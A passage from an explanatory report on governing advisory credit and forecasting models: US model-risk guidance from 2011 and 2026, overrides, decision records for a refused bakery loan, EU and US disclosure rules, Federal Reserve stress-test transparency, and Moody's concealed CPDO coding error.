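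Their criticism amounts to *effective challenge* only if they have the skill, independence and standing to get the model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or its use. By that standard, many critical reports and no changes would be a bad sign. By contrast, a committee that rejects a score affects one loan and leaves the model unchanged for the next applicant.

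The agencies also doubted that a model's users would challenge it enough. Users tend to question the parts that affect their own results or pay, and are less likely to object to errors in their favor. For example, lending staff with sales targets will complain if a model refuses too many customers, but may not if it accepts too many.

The bank might approve the model on condition that the developers correct its percentages and the committee does not use it for loans above $500,000. Risk-control staff need the authority to enforce such limits. If validation had found significant faults, the 2011 guidance would have called for the bank to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until the developers fixed them.

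Monitoring starts once the committee begins to use the model. Staff check that the incoming data are complete and accurate, which might have caught the false zeros in Allegheny County's child-welfare scores. They also examine overrides. Suppose the committee overrode the model to approve 150 companies with an average predicted default risk of 15%. If only nine defaulted, rather than the 22 or 23 that the model predicted, the committee apparently knew something that was not in the model.

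In 2011 the agencies regarded frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a likely sign that the model needed revision. But revision will not help if the committee did better than the model because it talked to the owners. The agencies gave no similar warning about very rare overrides, which can mean that nobody is examining the output any more.

Before retiring the model, the bank should run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. The 2011 inventory also included recently retired models, which is useful because loans approved with the old score may remain outstanding for years, and someone may later ask why the bank made them.

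### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's accompanying letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is numbered SR 26-2 and replaces SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's name for the 2011 guidance. The 2026 guidance differs from the 2011 guidance on several points that matter for advisory models.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
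|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that applies theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence, with pay practices that support it | Needs expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about change |
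| Validation | Validators normally have no part in developing or using the model, and the bank reviews each model at least once a year | Quality depends on the rigor of the review, not on the organization of the risk function, and there is no fixed interval |
| Overrides | The bank records the reasons and tracks the results | No mention |
| Vendor models | The vendor supplies development evidence and test results, and the bank plans for losing the vendor | The bank tries to understand the model and monitors its results, but may not receive the code or data |
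| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", without that test |
| Inventory | Models in use, in development or recently retired | Models in use or in development |

Most machine-learning credit models remain within the definition, because the new guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor "agentic", meaning able to act by itself. Many German banks use fixed rules to sort applications into green, yellow and red. If an American bank used these rules, they would often fall outside the definition. This leaves a gap in the control of upstream influence, because the rules can determine which applications a person sees.

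The new text also no longer defines the report as a component of the model. Users should still understand and communicate a model's limitations, but a validator has less explicit support for requiring changes to the committee's screen. The loss of the passage on overrides matters more, because that part of the 2011 guidance dealt most directly with what people do with a model's output and gave banks a reason to collect evidence on whether their officers improved on the model.

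Parts of the new text suit machine learning better than the old text did. Validators may struggle to explain the theory behind a model with thousands of variables. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now accept that validators may learn more from measures of interpretability or from comparing the model with others.

The vendor provisions matter to any bank that buys scores from a credit bureau. The bank often cannot inspect how the scores are calculated, as the SCHUFA case showed, but it can compare them with its own customers' repayments. The agencies have separately proposed new guidance on suppliers in general, to replace a 2023 version that they think banks and examiners often applied too broadly. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the comment period ran until 16 November 2026.

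### How much of this can a supervisor enforce?

The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also apply to smaller banks that have many complex models or activities beyond ordinary community banking. The $60 billion bank in the example is above the threshold, but most American banks are far smaller.

States may fill part of this gap. In September 2026, the umbrella group for state supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

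The federal guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize even a large bank for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The guidance itself omits "alone", but a footnote has much the same effect, since supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

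An examiner who finds that nobody has validated a credit model therefore cannot object merely because the bank ignored the guidance. She has to connect the omission to a legal violation or a danger to the bank, which is fairly easy after large losses but much harder before them. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which was written specifically about such models.

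#### The case for flexibility

The agencies argue that the same practice can suit one bank and be wrong for another with different risks. Uniform rules also use up skilled staff's time. For example, a bank with 200 models and 6,000 hours of validators' time a year could give each model 30 hours. If it instead gave 200 hours to each of the 20 most important models, it would still have about 11 hours for each of the others.

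Banks may also have read the old guidance more strictly than the agencies intended. In 2025 the OCC clarified that it did not require community banks to validate models every year. A small bank that thought it did may have paid consultants to retest a simple scorecard when checking the loans would have been more useful.

#### The risk for advisory models

This flexibility works only if banks choose the right models to test, and they can easily underrate one that only advises. A bank may reason that its committee makes the decision, so the model's score matters little. If the bank concludes that the model is immaterial, it may do no more than list it, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material.

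Suppose the bank withholds the score in some cases and finds that the score changes 15% of decisions on the $2 billion portfolio. If the loans are of similar size, the score affects about $300 million of lending, more than a fully automatic model would affect in a $200 million portfolio. Without such a test, the bank can assume that the score has almost no influence, and under the new guidance a supervisor has little basis for demanding evidence. Neither the old nor the new guidance calls for banks to measure influence directly.

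Banks have their own reasons to test models, since bad loans are expensive. That incentive is weaker for wrongful refusals, which never show up as losses. It is too early to know whether banks are testing advisory models less than before, but a decline in testing for wrongful refusals would be the hardest to notice.

It is also uncertain how readily examiners will press a bank on the subject. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to abandon other recent policies that make it harder to issue supervisory criticism. She was mainly concerned about cyber security, but the same limits could affect an examiner worried about a credit model.

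### The models that write

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider these technologies new and fast-changing. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that drafts a credit memo. Such a model also fitted the 2011 definition poorly, since that definition covered only quantitative outputs. But in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC also said that banks should subject more qualitative methods to a rigorous control process. The 2026 guidance leaves each bank to work out suitable controls.

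Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks. By June 2026, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since. The FDIC has issued a request that covers some AI risks, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

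On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, published a framework to help its examiners assess "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) recommends stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. It distinguishes a person who approves an output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can step in. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, for the more consequential uses, examiners may consider whether these people have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

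Advisory models get a fairly high risk rating in the framework's examples. Real-time credit decisions are in the top of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). However, the OCC also gives "internal drafting assistance" as an example of a use that could be less risky than a simple program with authority to start transactions. A model that writes credit memos fits both descriptions. If the bank calls it drafting, it may get very little of the close attention it would get as underwriting, even though a memo that omits a customer contract can decide a €5 million loan.

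Language models are also harder to test than scoring models, because they can give different answers to the same request and their suppliers may change them at any time. According to Steptoe, the OCC recognizes that a single validation may not be enough. For credit memos, a bank could keep old files whose most important facts it knows, and run them through the model after every update to see which of those facts the drafts leave out.

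The framework imposes no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) observes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Readers cannot tell how much the AI influenced it, and an examiner has the same difficulty with a credit memo.

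### Wider definitions in Britain, Canada and Singapore

Some other supervisors define models to include those with written output. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. The statement's definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, which the American guidance leaves out. The statement is narrower in that it applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital.

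Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Unlike the American guidance, it has no size threshold. Its definition of a model requires data to be processed into results but does not require the results to be numbers. Institutions must manage each model from design to decommissioning, with controls proportionate to its risk.

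In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines specifically for AI, including generative AI and agents. They would have financial institutions judge an AI system's materiality by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Reliance is the most useful of these criteria for an advisory model. To assess it honestly, a bank would need to know what its officers do when they disagree with the model's output, though it could still be tempted to base its assessment on its written procedures.

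### Who checks a central bank's own models?

None of these rules covers the models a central bank uses to set interest rates. The 2011 American guidance, for example, applied to institutions that the Federal Reserve or the OCC supervises, and the Federal Reserve does not supervise itself. A commercial bank's model for small loans can therefore face more outside scrutiny than a central bank forecast that affects borrowers across the country.

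Central banks can adopt the same practices voluntarily. In January 2025, a group of central bank risk managers convened by the BIS recommended that central banks set up a committee drawn from several departments to oversee AI, keep an inventory of AI tools, and assess and monitor their risks. At the Federal Reserve, staff independent of the developers already validate the models used in stress tests of commercial banks. Those models help determine how much capital the banks must hold, so the banks have a stronger reason to look for mistakes in them than any outside party has to look for mistakes in a particular inflation forecast.

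Published research provides some of the scrutiny. Lenza and his co-authors described the data, method and past errors of the ECB's forest in more detail than a commercial bank would normally reveal about a credit model. But they also developed the model, so their tests are development evidence, and someone else would have to validate it. The Bank of England's forecast evaluation report is closer to the monitoring that supervisors want from banks.

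Central banks also have far fewer results to learn from than lenders do. If the typical error of a quarterly inflation forecast rose from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, the bank would have only twelve errors to examine after three years. Even if those errors were independent and normally distributed, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the change only about two times in three. The lender in the earlier example had 800 loans in a single risk band and could find a similar problem within a year.

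A central bank therefore has to rely more on people who examine the model's design, and they need enough standing to get it changed. If they report to the head of the forecasting department, they may hesitate to criticize a model that their boss has just presented to the committee. Reporting to a deputy governor outside that department would give them more independence. They would also need to see how the staff use the output, because even when a forest is well tested, the committee can mistake its forecast and its risk warning for two separate opinions.

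## What must be recorded so that an advised decision can be audited?

To audit a decision that its staff made with a model, a bank needs a *decision record*, the stored evidence of what the model produced, what the deciders saw, what they decided and why. Even thorough documentation of the model may not explain a particular decision. The validation file describes how the developers built the model, how accurate it was on past loans and where the bank may use it. That description is the same for every application until the model changes, so it doesn't show what a committee saw when it refused one baker a loan, or whether the members had opened her accounts before deciding.

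An auditor needs both the validation file and the decision record because they reveal different faults. The validation file may show that the model predicts badly for bakeries, but only the decision record can show that a baker's score included another customer's late payment.

### One refused loan, field by field

Suppose a baker who trades in her own name asks for €80,000 over five years to replace an oven and refit her shop. A loan officer reviews the application and writes a memo, and a committee of three decides. The bank's model estimates the chance of default within a year, and its software recommends refusal at 10% or above. A complete record might look like this:

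| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with a 10% threshold for refusal | Which model and which rule produced the recommendation? |
| Input snapshot | The 41 values the model received at 09:12 on 12 May, including two late payments | Were the data correct, and can the bank reproduce the score? |
| Output as displayed | "Default risk 14%: decline", in red, with no range | What did people see, as opposed to what the model calculated? |
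| Time seen | Officer at 10:05 on 12 May; committee members on 13 May, with the memo | Which later steps could the output have influenced? |
| Other evidence | Accounts, bank statements, a 25-minute call; two of the three members opened the accounts | Did anyone have a way to check the output? |
| View recorded beforehand | Officer at 09:40 on 12 May: 8% risk, lend €60,000 | What would she have recommended without the model? |
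| Decision | Refused by two votes to one on 14 May | Who decided, and when? |
| Reasons | Two late payments; repayments would take 45% of free cash | What should the bank tell the applicant? |
| Dissent | One member thought the late payments were untypical and wanted to call the supplier | Did the committee hear an objection, and did it follow it up? |
| Override | None | Did the committee depart from the recommendation? |

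The officer would at first have lent €60,000. She saw the score 25 minutes later and then wrote a memo recommending refusal. This sequence suggests that the score changed her mind, but a bank that counted only overrides would record the case as ordinary agreement. The accounts may have changed her mind instead, and earlier drafts of the memo might help to settle that.

Suppose the baker complains, and an auditor finds that one of the late payments belonged to a customer with a similar name. The auditor reruns version 3.2 with a single late payment. The estimate falls to 9%, and the software recommends lending. He can do this only because the bank saved the input values themselves. If the record had only pointed to the baker's entry in a database that someone had since corrected, he could not have reproduced the 14% and might never have found the mistake.

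The software can fill in most of these fields. People have to write the first view, the reasons and the dissent, and a busy committee will be tempted to use stock phrases. "Weak cash flow" could appear in 300 refusals without explaining any of them, whereas "repayments would take 45% of free cash" gives the auditor a figure to check. Even sincere reasons are weaker evidence than the recorded times, because people are poor judges of what influenced them, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggested.

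If a language model drafted the memo, the bank should also keep the draft, the instructions, the passages the search program found and the officer's changes, because it may not be able to recreate them later.

### What an auditor can calculate from many records

One record can explain a refusal, but an auditor needs many to judge whether the committee improves on the model. Suppose the bank has these results for 1,000 applications:

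| Recommendation | Committee lent | Of those, defaulted within a year | Committee refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend (600) | 540 | 27 | 60 |
| Refuse (400) | 80 | 8 | 320 |

The committee overrode the model in 140 cases, or 14%. It rejected 10% of the recommendations to lend and 20% of the recommendations to refuse.

Ten percent of the loans that the committee made against the model's advice defaulted, compared with 5% of those it made on the model's advice. The committee was choosing from riskier applicants when it overrode the model, so the higher rate doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes. As in the earlier example of monitoring overrides, it is better to compare the defaults with the model's own estimates. If these averaged 15% for the 80 borrowers, the expected number of defaults was 12. Only eight defaulted, so the committee seems to have picked some of the better applicants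 in this riskier group. But with the costs used earlier, where a default loses nine times what a good loan earns, the loans only broke even, because the gains from the 72 good loans exactly offset the losses from the eight defaults.

Eighty loans are also too few for a firm conclusion. The underlying default rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%, so the exceptions could be very profitable or very expensive.

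An auditor can compare reviewers too, but only if they handle similar applications. An officer who gets the hard applications will override more often and see more defaults than her colleagues, even if she is the best of them. Assigning applications at random avoids this problem.

An auditor can test the model's influence most directly by replaying decisions with a changed output. The auditor takes 200 similar closed files on which the model recommended refusal, changes the recommendation to "lend" on a random half, and gives all of them to reviewers who have not seen them before. If the reviewers refuse 70 of the hundred unchanged files and 52 of the hundred changed ones, changing the recommendation changed the decision in about 18 of every hundred files, with a margin of error of about 13. Rerunning the model on the baker's corrected data shows what the committee should have seen. The replay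 with reviewers gives some idea of what a committee would have done about it, although reviewers may be less careful when no one's loan depends on the answer.

### The loans nobody made

In the table above, 380 applicants have no repayment record because the committee refused them. Statisticians call this a *selection problem*. The bank observes outcomes only for the applicants it selected, and it selected them because they looked better than the rest.

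The bank observes repayment only on loans it approves, which particularly limits the audit of overrides. It will learn whether the 80 approvals against the model's advice were sensible, but never whether the 60 refusals against that advice were. An audit based on repayment therefore finds bad loans but misses wrongful refusals.

The auditor also cannot assume that the other 320 applicants the model recommended refusing would have defaulted at the same 10% rate as the 80 who got loans, because the committee presumably had reasons for preferring the 80. Without any assumption about the 320, he can say only that between 2% and 82% of the 400 would have defaulted. The rate is 2% if all 320 would have repaid and 82% if none would have.

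A bank can narrow this range by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it approved 50 with an average risk of 15%, it could expect seven or eight defaults, and the trial would cost about as much as the bank earns from 25 good loans. It would learn the default rate of such applicants to within about ten percentage points. Borrowers also take a risk, since one who defaults may lose her business. The bank could limit the trial to applicants just above the threshold, but it would then learn little about those further above it.

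Randomly assigning applicants to committees is a cheaper method. Suppose a strict committee lends to 600 of its 1,000 applicants and 24 of them default, while a lenient committee lends to 700 of its 1,000 and 42 default. The lenient committee made 100 more loans and had 18 more defaults, so about 18% of the additional borrowers defaulted. This is well above the break-even rate of 10%, which suggests that the strict committee was right to refuse such applicants. The calculation assumes that the lenient committee would also have approved everyone the strict one did. The margin of error on the 18 additional defaults is also wide, at about 16 either way.

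The bank can also ask a credit bureau how refused applicants fared with other lenders. But those who found another lender were probably safer than those who did not, and they may have borrowed on different terms.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires more documentation of the model than of the decision. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before selling it or putting it into use. The documentation covers the system's design, data, testing and arrangements for human oversight. Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks. These duties begin in December 2027 for credit scoring.

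A log that satisfies Article 12 could leave out much of the baker's record, because the article does not mention an officer's first view, the committee's reasons or a dissent. It lists minimum contents, including the input data and the people who verified the result, only for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, which would be far too short for a five-year loan. Banks must keep theirs with the documentation that financial law already requires, so the retention period depends mostly on that law. But the GDPR forbids a bank to keep personal data for longer than it needs them.

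Article 86 deals more directly with the decision itself. If a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms someone, that person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right isn't limited to solely automated decisions, so it could cover the baker even if the committee discussed her application at length. But it depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so lenders probably won't have to answer such requests before December 2027 either.

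To explain the model's role honestly, the bank has to know what that role was. The statement "The score was one factor among several" is true whether the score decided the case or everybody ignored it. With the record above, the bank could tell the baker that the officer was inclined to lend until she saw the score.

#### Explaining the procedure actually applied

The case of an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment, clarified how much a company must explain about an automated decision under the GDPR. A mobile phone company refused her a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little. The City of Vienna then had to enforce that ruling, and the Vienna administrative court asked the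 CJEU what the company had to disclose.

The CJEU answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could follow it. The judges suggested that a company might explain how much different data would have changed the result. The baker could be told, for example, that one late payment instead of two would have reduced her estimated risk from 14% to 9%. A bank that has not saved the model version and the inputs cannot describe what it actually applied, only how its scoring generally works.

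Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a company making this claim must now show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs both sides' interests. An Austrian rule had generally restricted access where trade secrets were at stake (Antunes, 2025), but the CJEU found that national law cannot settle the matter in advance. A lender can still protect its formula from competitors, but it needs records that a judge could examine in private.

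The Wiesbaden court applied this ruling to SCHUFA. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so if the baker's committee did not draw strongly on the score, she might have to wait until Article 86 applies to get a comparable explanation.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

An American lender would have to give the baker its reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and covers both business and consumer loans. If her annual revenue was $1 million or less, the lender would have to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. In this *adverse-action notice*, it could either state the principal reasons or tell her that she may request them. The reasons must be specific, so it would not be enough to say that she did not reach the required score.

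The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine credit scores with human judgement. If the score alone led to refusal, the reasons given must come from the factors in the score. If the score fell in a gray area and a person then assessed the application and refused the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. This works well when the two stages are separate. But the baker's loan officer saw the score before writing her assessment, and a list of reasons from both would not show that the score had changed the assessment. The notice could accurately cite the late payments and the strain on the baker's cash, and the baker still would not learn that the officer had been inclined to lend.

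The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it warned them not to pick the nearest item on a sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not amend Regulation B, so lenders must still give the principal reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's explanation of how to do this with a model that uses thousands of variables.

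Regulation B also generally requires lenders to keep records for only 25 months after notifying a consumer of a decision, and 12 months after notifying a small business. An auditor checking how a year's overrides turned out could find that the bank has already deleted its records of the refusals.

### What outsiders can reconstruct at a central bank

Central banks publish more about their decisions than lenders do, but outsiders still have to work with incomplete records.

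| Institution | Forecasts and models | Accounts of meetings |
|---|---|---|
| European Central Bank | Staff projections, the design of its inflation forest and some of the forest's past runs | An account about four weeks later, without individual votes |
| Federal Reserve | Staff forecasts after five years, and the code of a large economic model | Minutes after three weeks, full transcripts after five years |
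| Bank of England | A forecast for which the committee takes responsibility, but no separate staff forecast | Minutes with named votes at once, transcripts after eight years |

At the Federal Reserve, this was enough for the Romers to test whether the committee had improved on its staff's forecasts. At the ECB, outsiders can compare the forest's published vintages with inflation, but not with what Council members would have expected without the forest. None of the three publishes each person's view before seeing the output or the time they saw it, which were the most revealing fields in the baker's record.

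Outsiders can often judge whether a central bank's forecast was good, but they can seldom tell whether it changed a vote. The transcripts provide the best evidence, because a researcher can see when a member cited a staff estimate and compare it with how she voted. But a member may also rely on an estimate without mentioning it.

### The lawsuit over the stress-test models

The models in the Federal Reserve's annual stress test became the subject of a lawsuit because banks wanted to see and challenge them. Their results enter a formula for how much capital a bank must hold, but the arguments about publishing the models also apply to those that only inform a committee.

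In its supervisory stress test, the Federal Reserve projects how large banks would fare in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that each bank's *stress capital buffer* is the fall in its capital ratio from the start of the test to the lowest point, plus four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio falls from 12.5% to 9.5% and its dividends come to 0.5%, the buffer is 3.5%. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $17.5 billion. If the model's projected losses lowered the ratio by another 0.2 percentage points, the buffer would rise by $1 billion.

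On 23 December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its stress test models. Banking and business groups sued it in an Ohio federal court the next day, arguing that it had set capital requirements without the public notice and comment that federal law requires (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024)). They conceded that the promised changes might address "some if not all" of their concerns, but they faced a January filing deadline and wanted to keep their right to sue (Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*). Both sides agreed to pause the case while the Federal Reserve worked on its proposals, and in October 2025 they asked the court to extend the pause again (ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025)).

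The proposals followed on 24 October. The Federal Reserve published detailed documentation of its models and offered to do so every year, and to invite public comment on the scenarios and any material change to the models. On 1 December it also published the combined results of the 2025 test under both the old and the proposed models, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025). An auditor would want this kind of replay because only the models changed.

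Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) calculated that the proposed models of credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion in total. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new model relies on estimates from the banks, which they have a reason to make optimistic.

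In February 2026, the Federal Reserve kept existing buffers until 2027 so that it could correct its models first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again, saying that the comment process had left banks with outdated buffers. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020. The 2026 test still used the earlier method, so this result is not evidence that the new models are lenient. A mild scenario may have contributed, because Barr had described the one proposed for that year as at the low end of severity.

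The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028, it will also average the results of two consecutive tests, which it expects to help roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). On 3 December, the bank groups told the Ohio court that they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*), so the court never decided whether the Federal Reserve had been legally required to publish the models.

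### Gaming and guarded talk

Barr's main worry is that banks will use the published models to look safer than they are. Suppose a model projects a 4% loss on two kinds of loan in a recession, but a bank's own data suggest 4% for the first and 7% for the second, which pays more interest. If the bank moves $20 billion from the first kind to the second, its likely losses in a recession rise by $600 million, but its buffer stays the same. If many banks do this, they will all be exposed to the same mistake in the model.

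He also expects the comments to be one-sided, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that lower them. Model developers inside banks have a similar problem with lending staff, as the 2011 supervisory guidance recognized. Academic researchers and advocacy groups can now object to the lenient assumptions, though they have less money at stake and cannot see the confidential loan data that banks submit.

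Secrecy also has drawbacks. Before October 2025, outsiders could not have checked Barr's $115 billion figure or the Federal Reserve's claim that other changes offset it. Banks could also guess at the models from years of their own results, so secrecy hid the models more effectively from the public than from the firms most able to exploit them. How much gaming will increase is still unknown, because the published models will first be used in the 2027 test.

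The risk that people will game a model depends on what they can gain from knowing it. Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Barr suggested separating capital levels from the test results. That would leave banks with less to gain. An applicant who knows a credit model's factors can sometimes improve her score without becoming a safer borrower, for example by moving money between accounts before she applies. Nobody can easily manipulate a forecast built on euro-area unemployment and wages in this way. The case for publishing an inflation model is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing a stress test's exact coefficients.

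Publishing deliberations carries a different risk, that people will stop saying what they think. In 1993, the Federal Reserve agreed to release transcripts of FOMC meetings after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared discussions before and after this change and found signs that inexperienced members prepared better but also conformed more. By their measure of who influenced later discussion, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. This is fairly reassuring about a five-year delay, but it doesn't show that immediate publication would do as little harm.

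A credit committee has less need to publish anything. It should give the baker its reasons at once, but the members' first views and any dissent can go to an auditor who does not set their bonuses. If the members' own manager reads these records every week, the members will probably start recording first views that match the model's output.

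## Who answers when an advised decision goes wrong?

Suppose the bank discovers that it refused the baker's loan because its model counted someone else's late payment as hers. She will want an explanation and a fresh decision. The bank's supervisor will want to know how the mistake got through and how many other files it affected. A court may have to decide whether anyone owes her compensation. If thousands of applicants were refused loans because of the same error, members of parliament may want to question the chief executive. The bank can satisfy one of them without satisfying the others, for example by paying the baker a settlement but leaving the model unchanged.

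In lending, the bank as an institution bears most of the responsibility when an advised decision goes wrong. The table shows how much usually falls on the people and companies involved with the model, and includes a monetary policy committee for comparison.

| | To the person affected | To the supervisor | To the courts | To parliament and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Through the bank | Through the bank | Rarely in person | Hardly ever |
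| Vendor | Sometimes directly, as with SCHUFA | Mostly through the bank | Can be liable for careless work | If a committee invites it |
| Validator | Through the bank | Through the bank | Rarely in person | Hardly ever |
| Executive | Through the bank | By name in Britain | Can contest a regulator's penalty | If a committee calls her |
| Credit committee | Through the reasons the bank gives | Through the bank | Rarely in person | Hardly ever |
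| Monetary committee | No individual remedy | No outside supervisor | Limited review | Regularly, but mainly for results |

Developers and validators know most about a model's faults, but they answer almost entirely to their employer. That works as long as the employer wants to hear about the faults. Two credit-rating precedents that predate machine learning show what can happen when the employer doesn't want to hear, and when the fault lies with an outside supplier.

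### Moody's: a committee that knew

In 2006 the rating agency Moody's began rating a new kind of investment, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). In a CPDO, a company created for the purpose sold notes to investors, put the money into safe assets, and earned extra income by insuring corporate debt against default. Borrowed exposure, or leverage, magnified its gains and losses. Moody's had no model for such notes, so it built one. In September it gave the first notes its highest rating, Aaa, and by the end of the year it had rated notes from twelve issuers.

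The following January, a Moody's analyst in New York tried to find out why an investment bank's model gave different results from Moody's model, and discovered a coding error in the Moody's model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later investigated and found that the error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers, whose notes had a face value of just under $1 billion (SEC, 2010). A notch is one step on the rating scale, and Aa3 is three notches below Aaa. The system had worked well up to this point, because the analyst had followed up a difference between two models' results and found the error.

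Moody's corrected the code on 12 February 2007 but did not change the ratings. On 27 April the rating committee, which met in France and Britain, voted not to downgrade the notes. The notes were generally performing well, so the members thought they could not explain a downgrade without announcing the error. They also worried about investors who had relied on the original ratings and about Moody's reputation, which was already suffering from press criticism of another of its methods. They did not want to show that a competitor had been right to criticize the CPDO ratings. Moody's own rules allowed a committee to consider only analytical factors. In a January email, one member had said they would rather choose assumptions that kept the ratings up than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug".

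The committee began to downgrade the notes a year later, citing market movements since then without mentioning the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error in May 2008, using internal Moody's documents. Moody's then investigated, and dismissed the group managing director and two team managing directors.

Most remedies for automation bias would not have helped here. The five members were senior staff with the competence, information and authority that oversight rules require, and they knew exactly what was wrong. But a correction would have embarrassed them and their employer immediately, while investors would bear any losses from doing nothing, perhaps years later. The SEC concluded that members believed they could break Moody's procedures without anyone finding out.

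The SEC decided against a fraud case over a Moody's committee that had broken the rules, because it was unsure that American law covered conduct in Europe. It published a warning to rating agencies instead. The Moody's executive who certified the company's application for registration in June 2007, including its description of how committees worked, did not know about the violation. Congress has since extended the courts' jurisdiction and required rating agencies' boards to oversee the controls on their methods. The committee members' emails revealed their reasons, which the official explanation for the downgrades had concealed.

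A lender could face the same temptation if it discovered that its model had wrongly refused 2,000 people. If the executives who approved the model also decide whether to tell the applicants, they have a reason to keep quiet. Someone with no stake in the earlier approval should make that decision.

### Standard & Poor's: a supplier that had to pay

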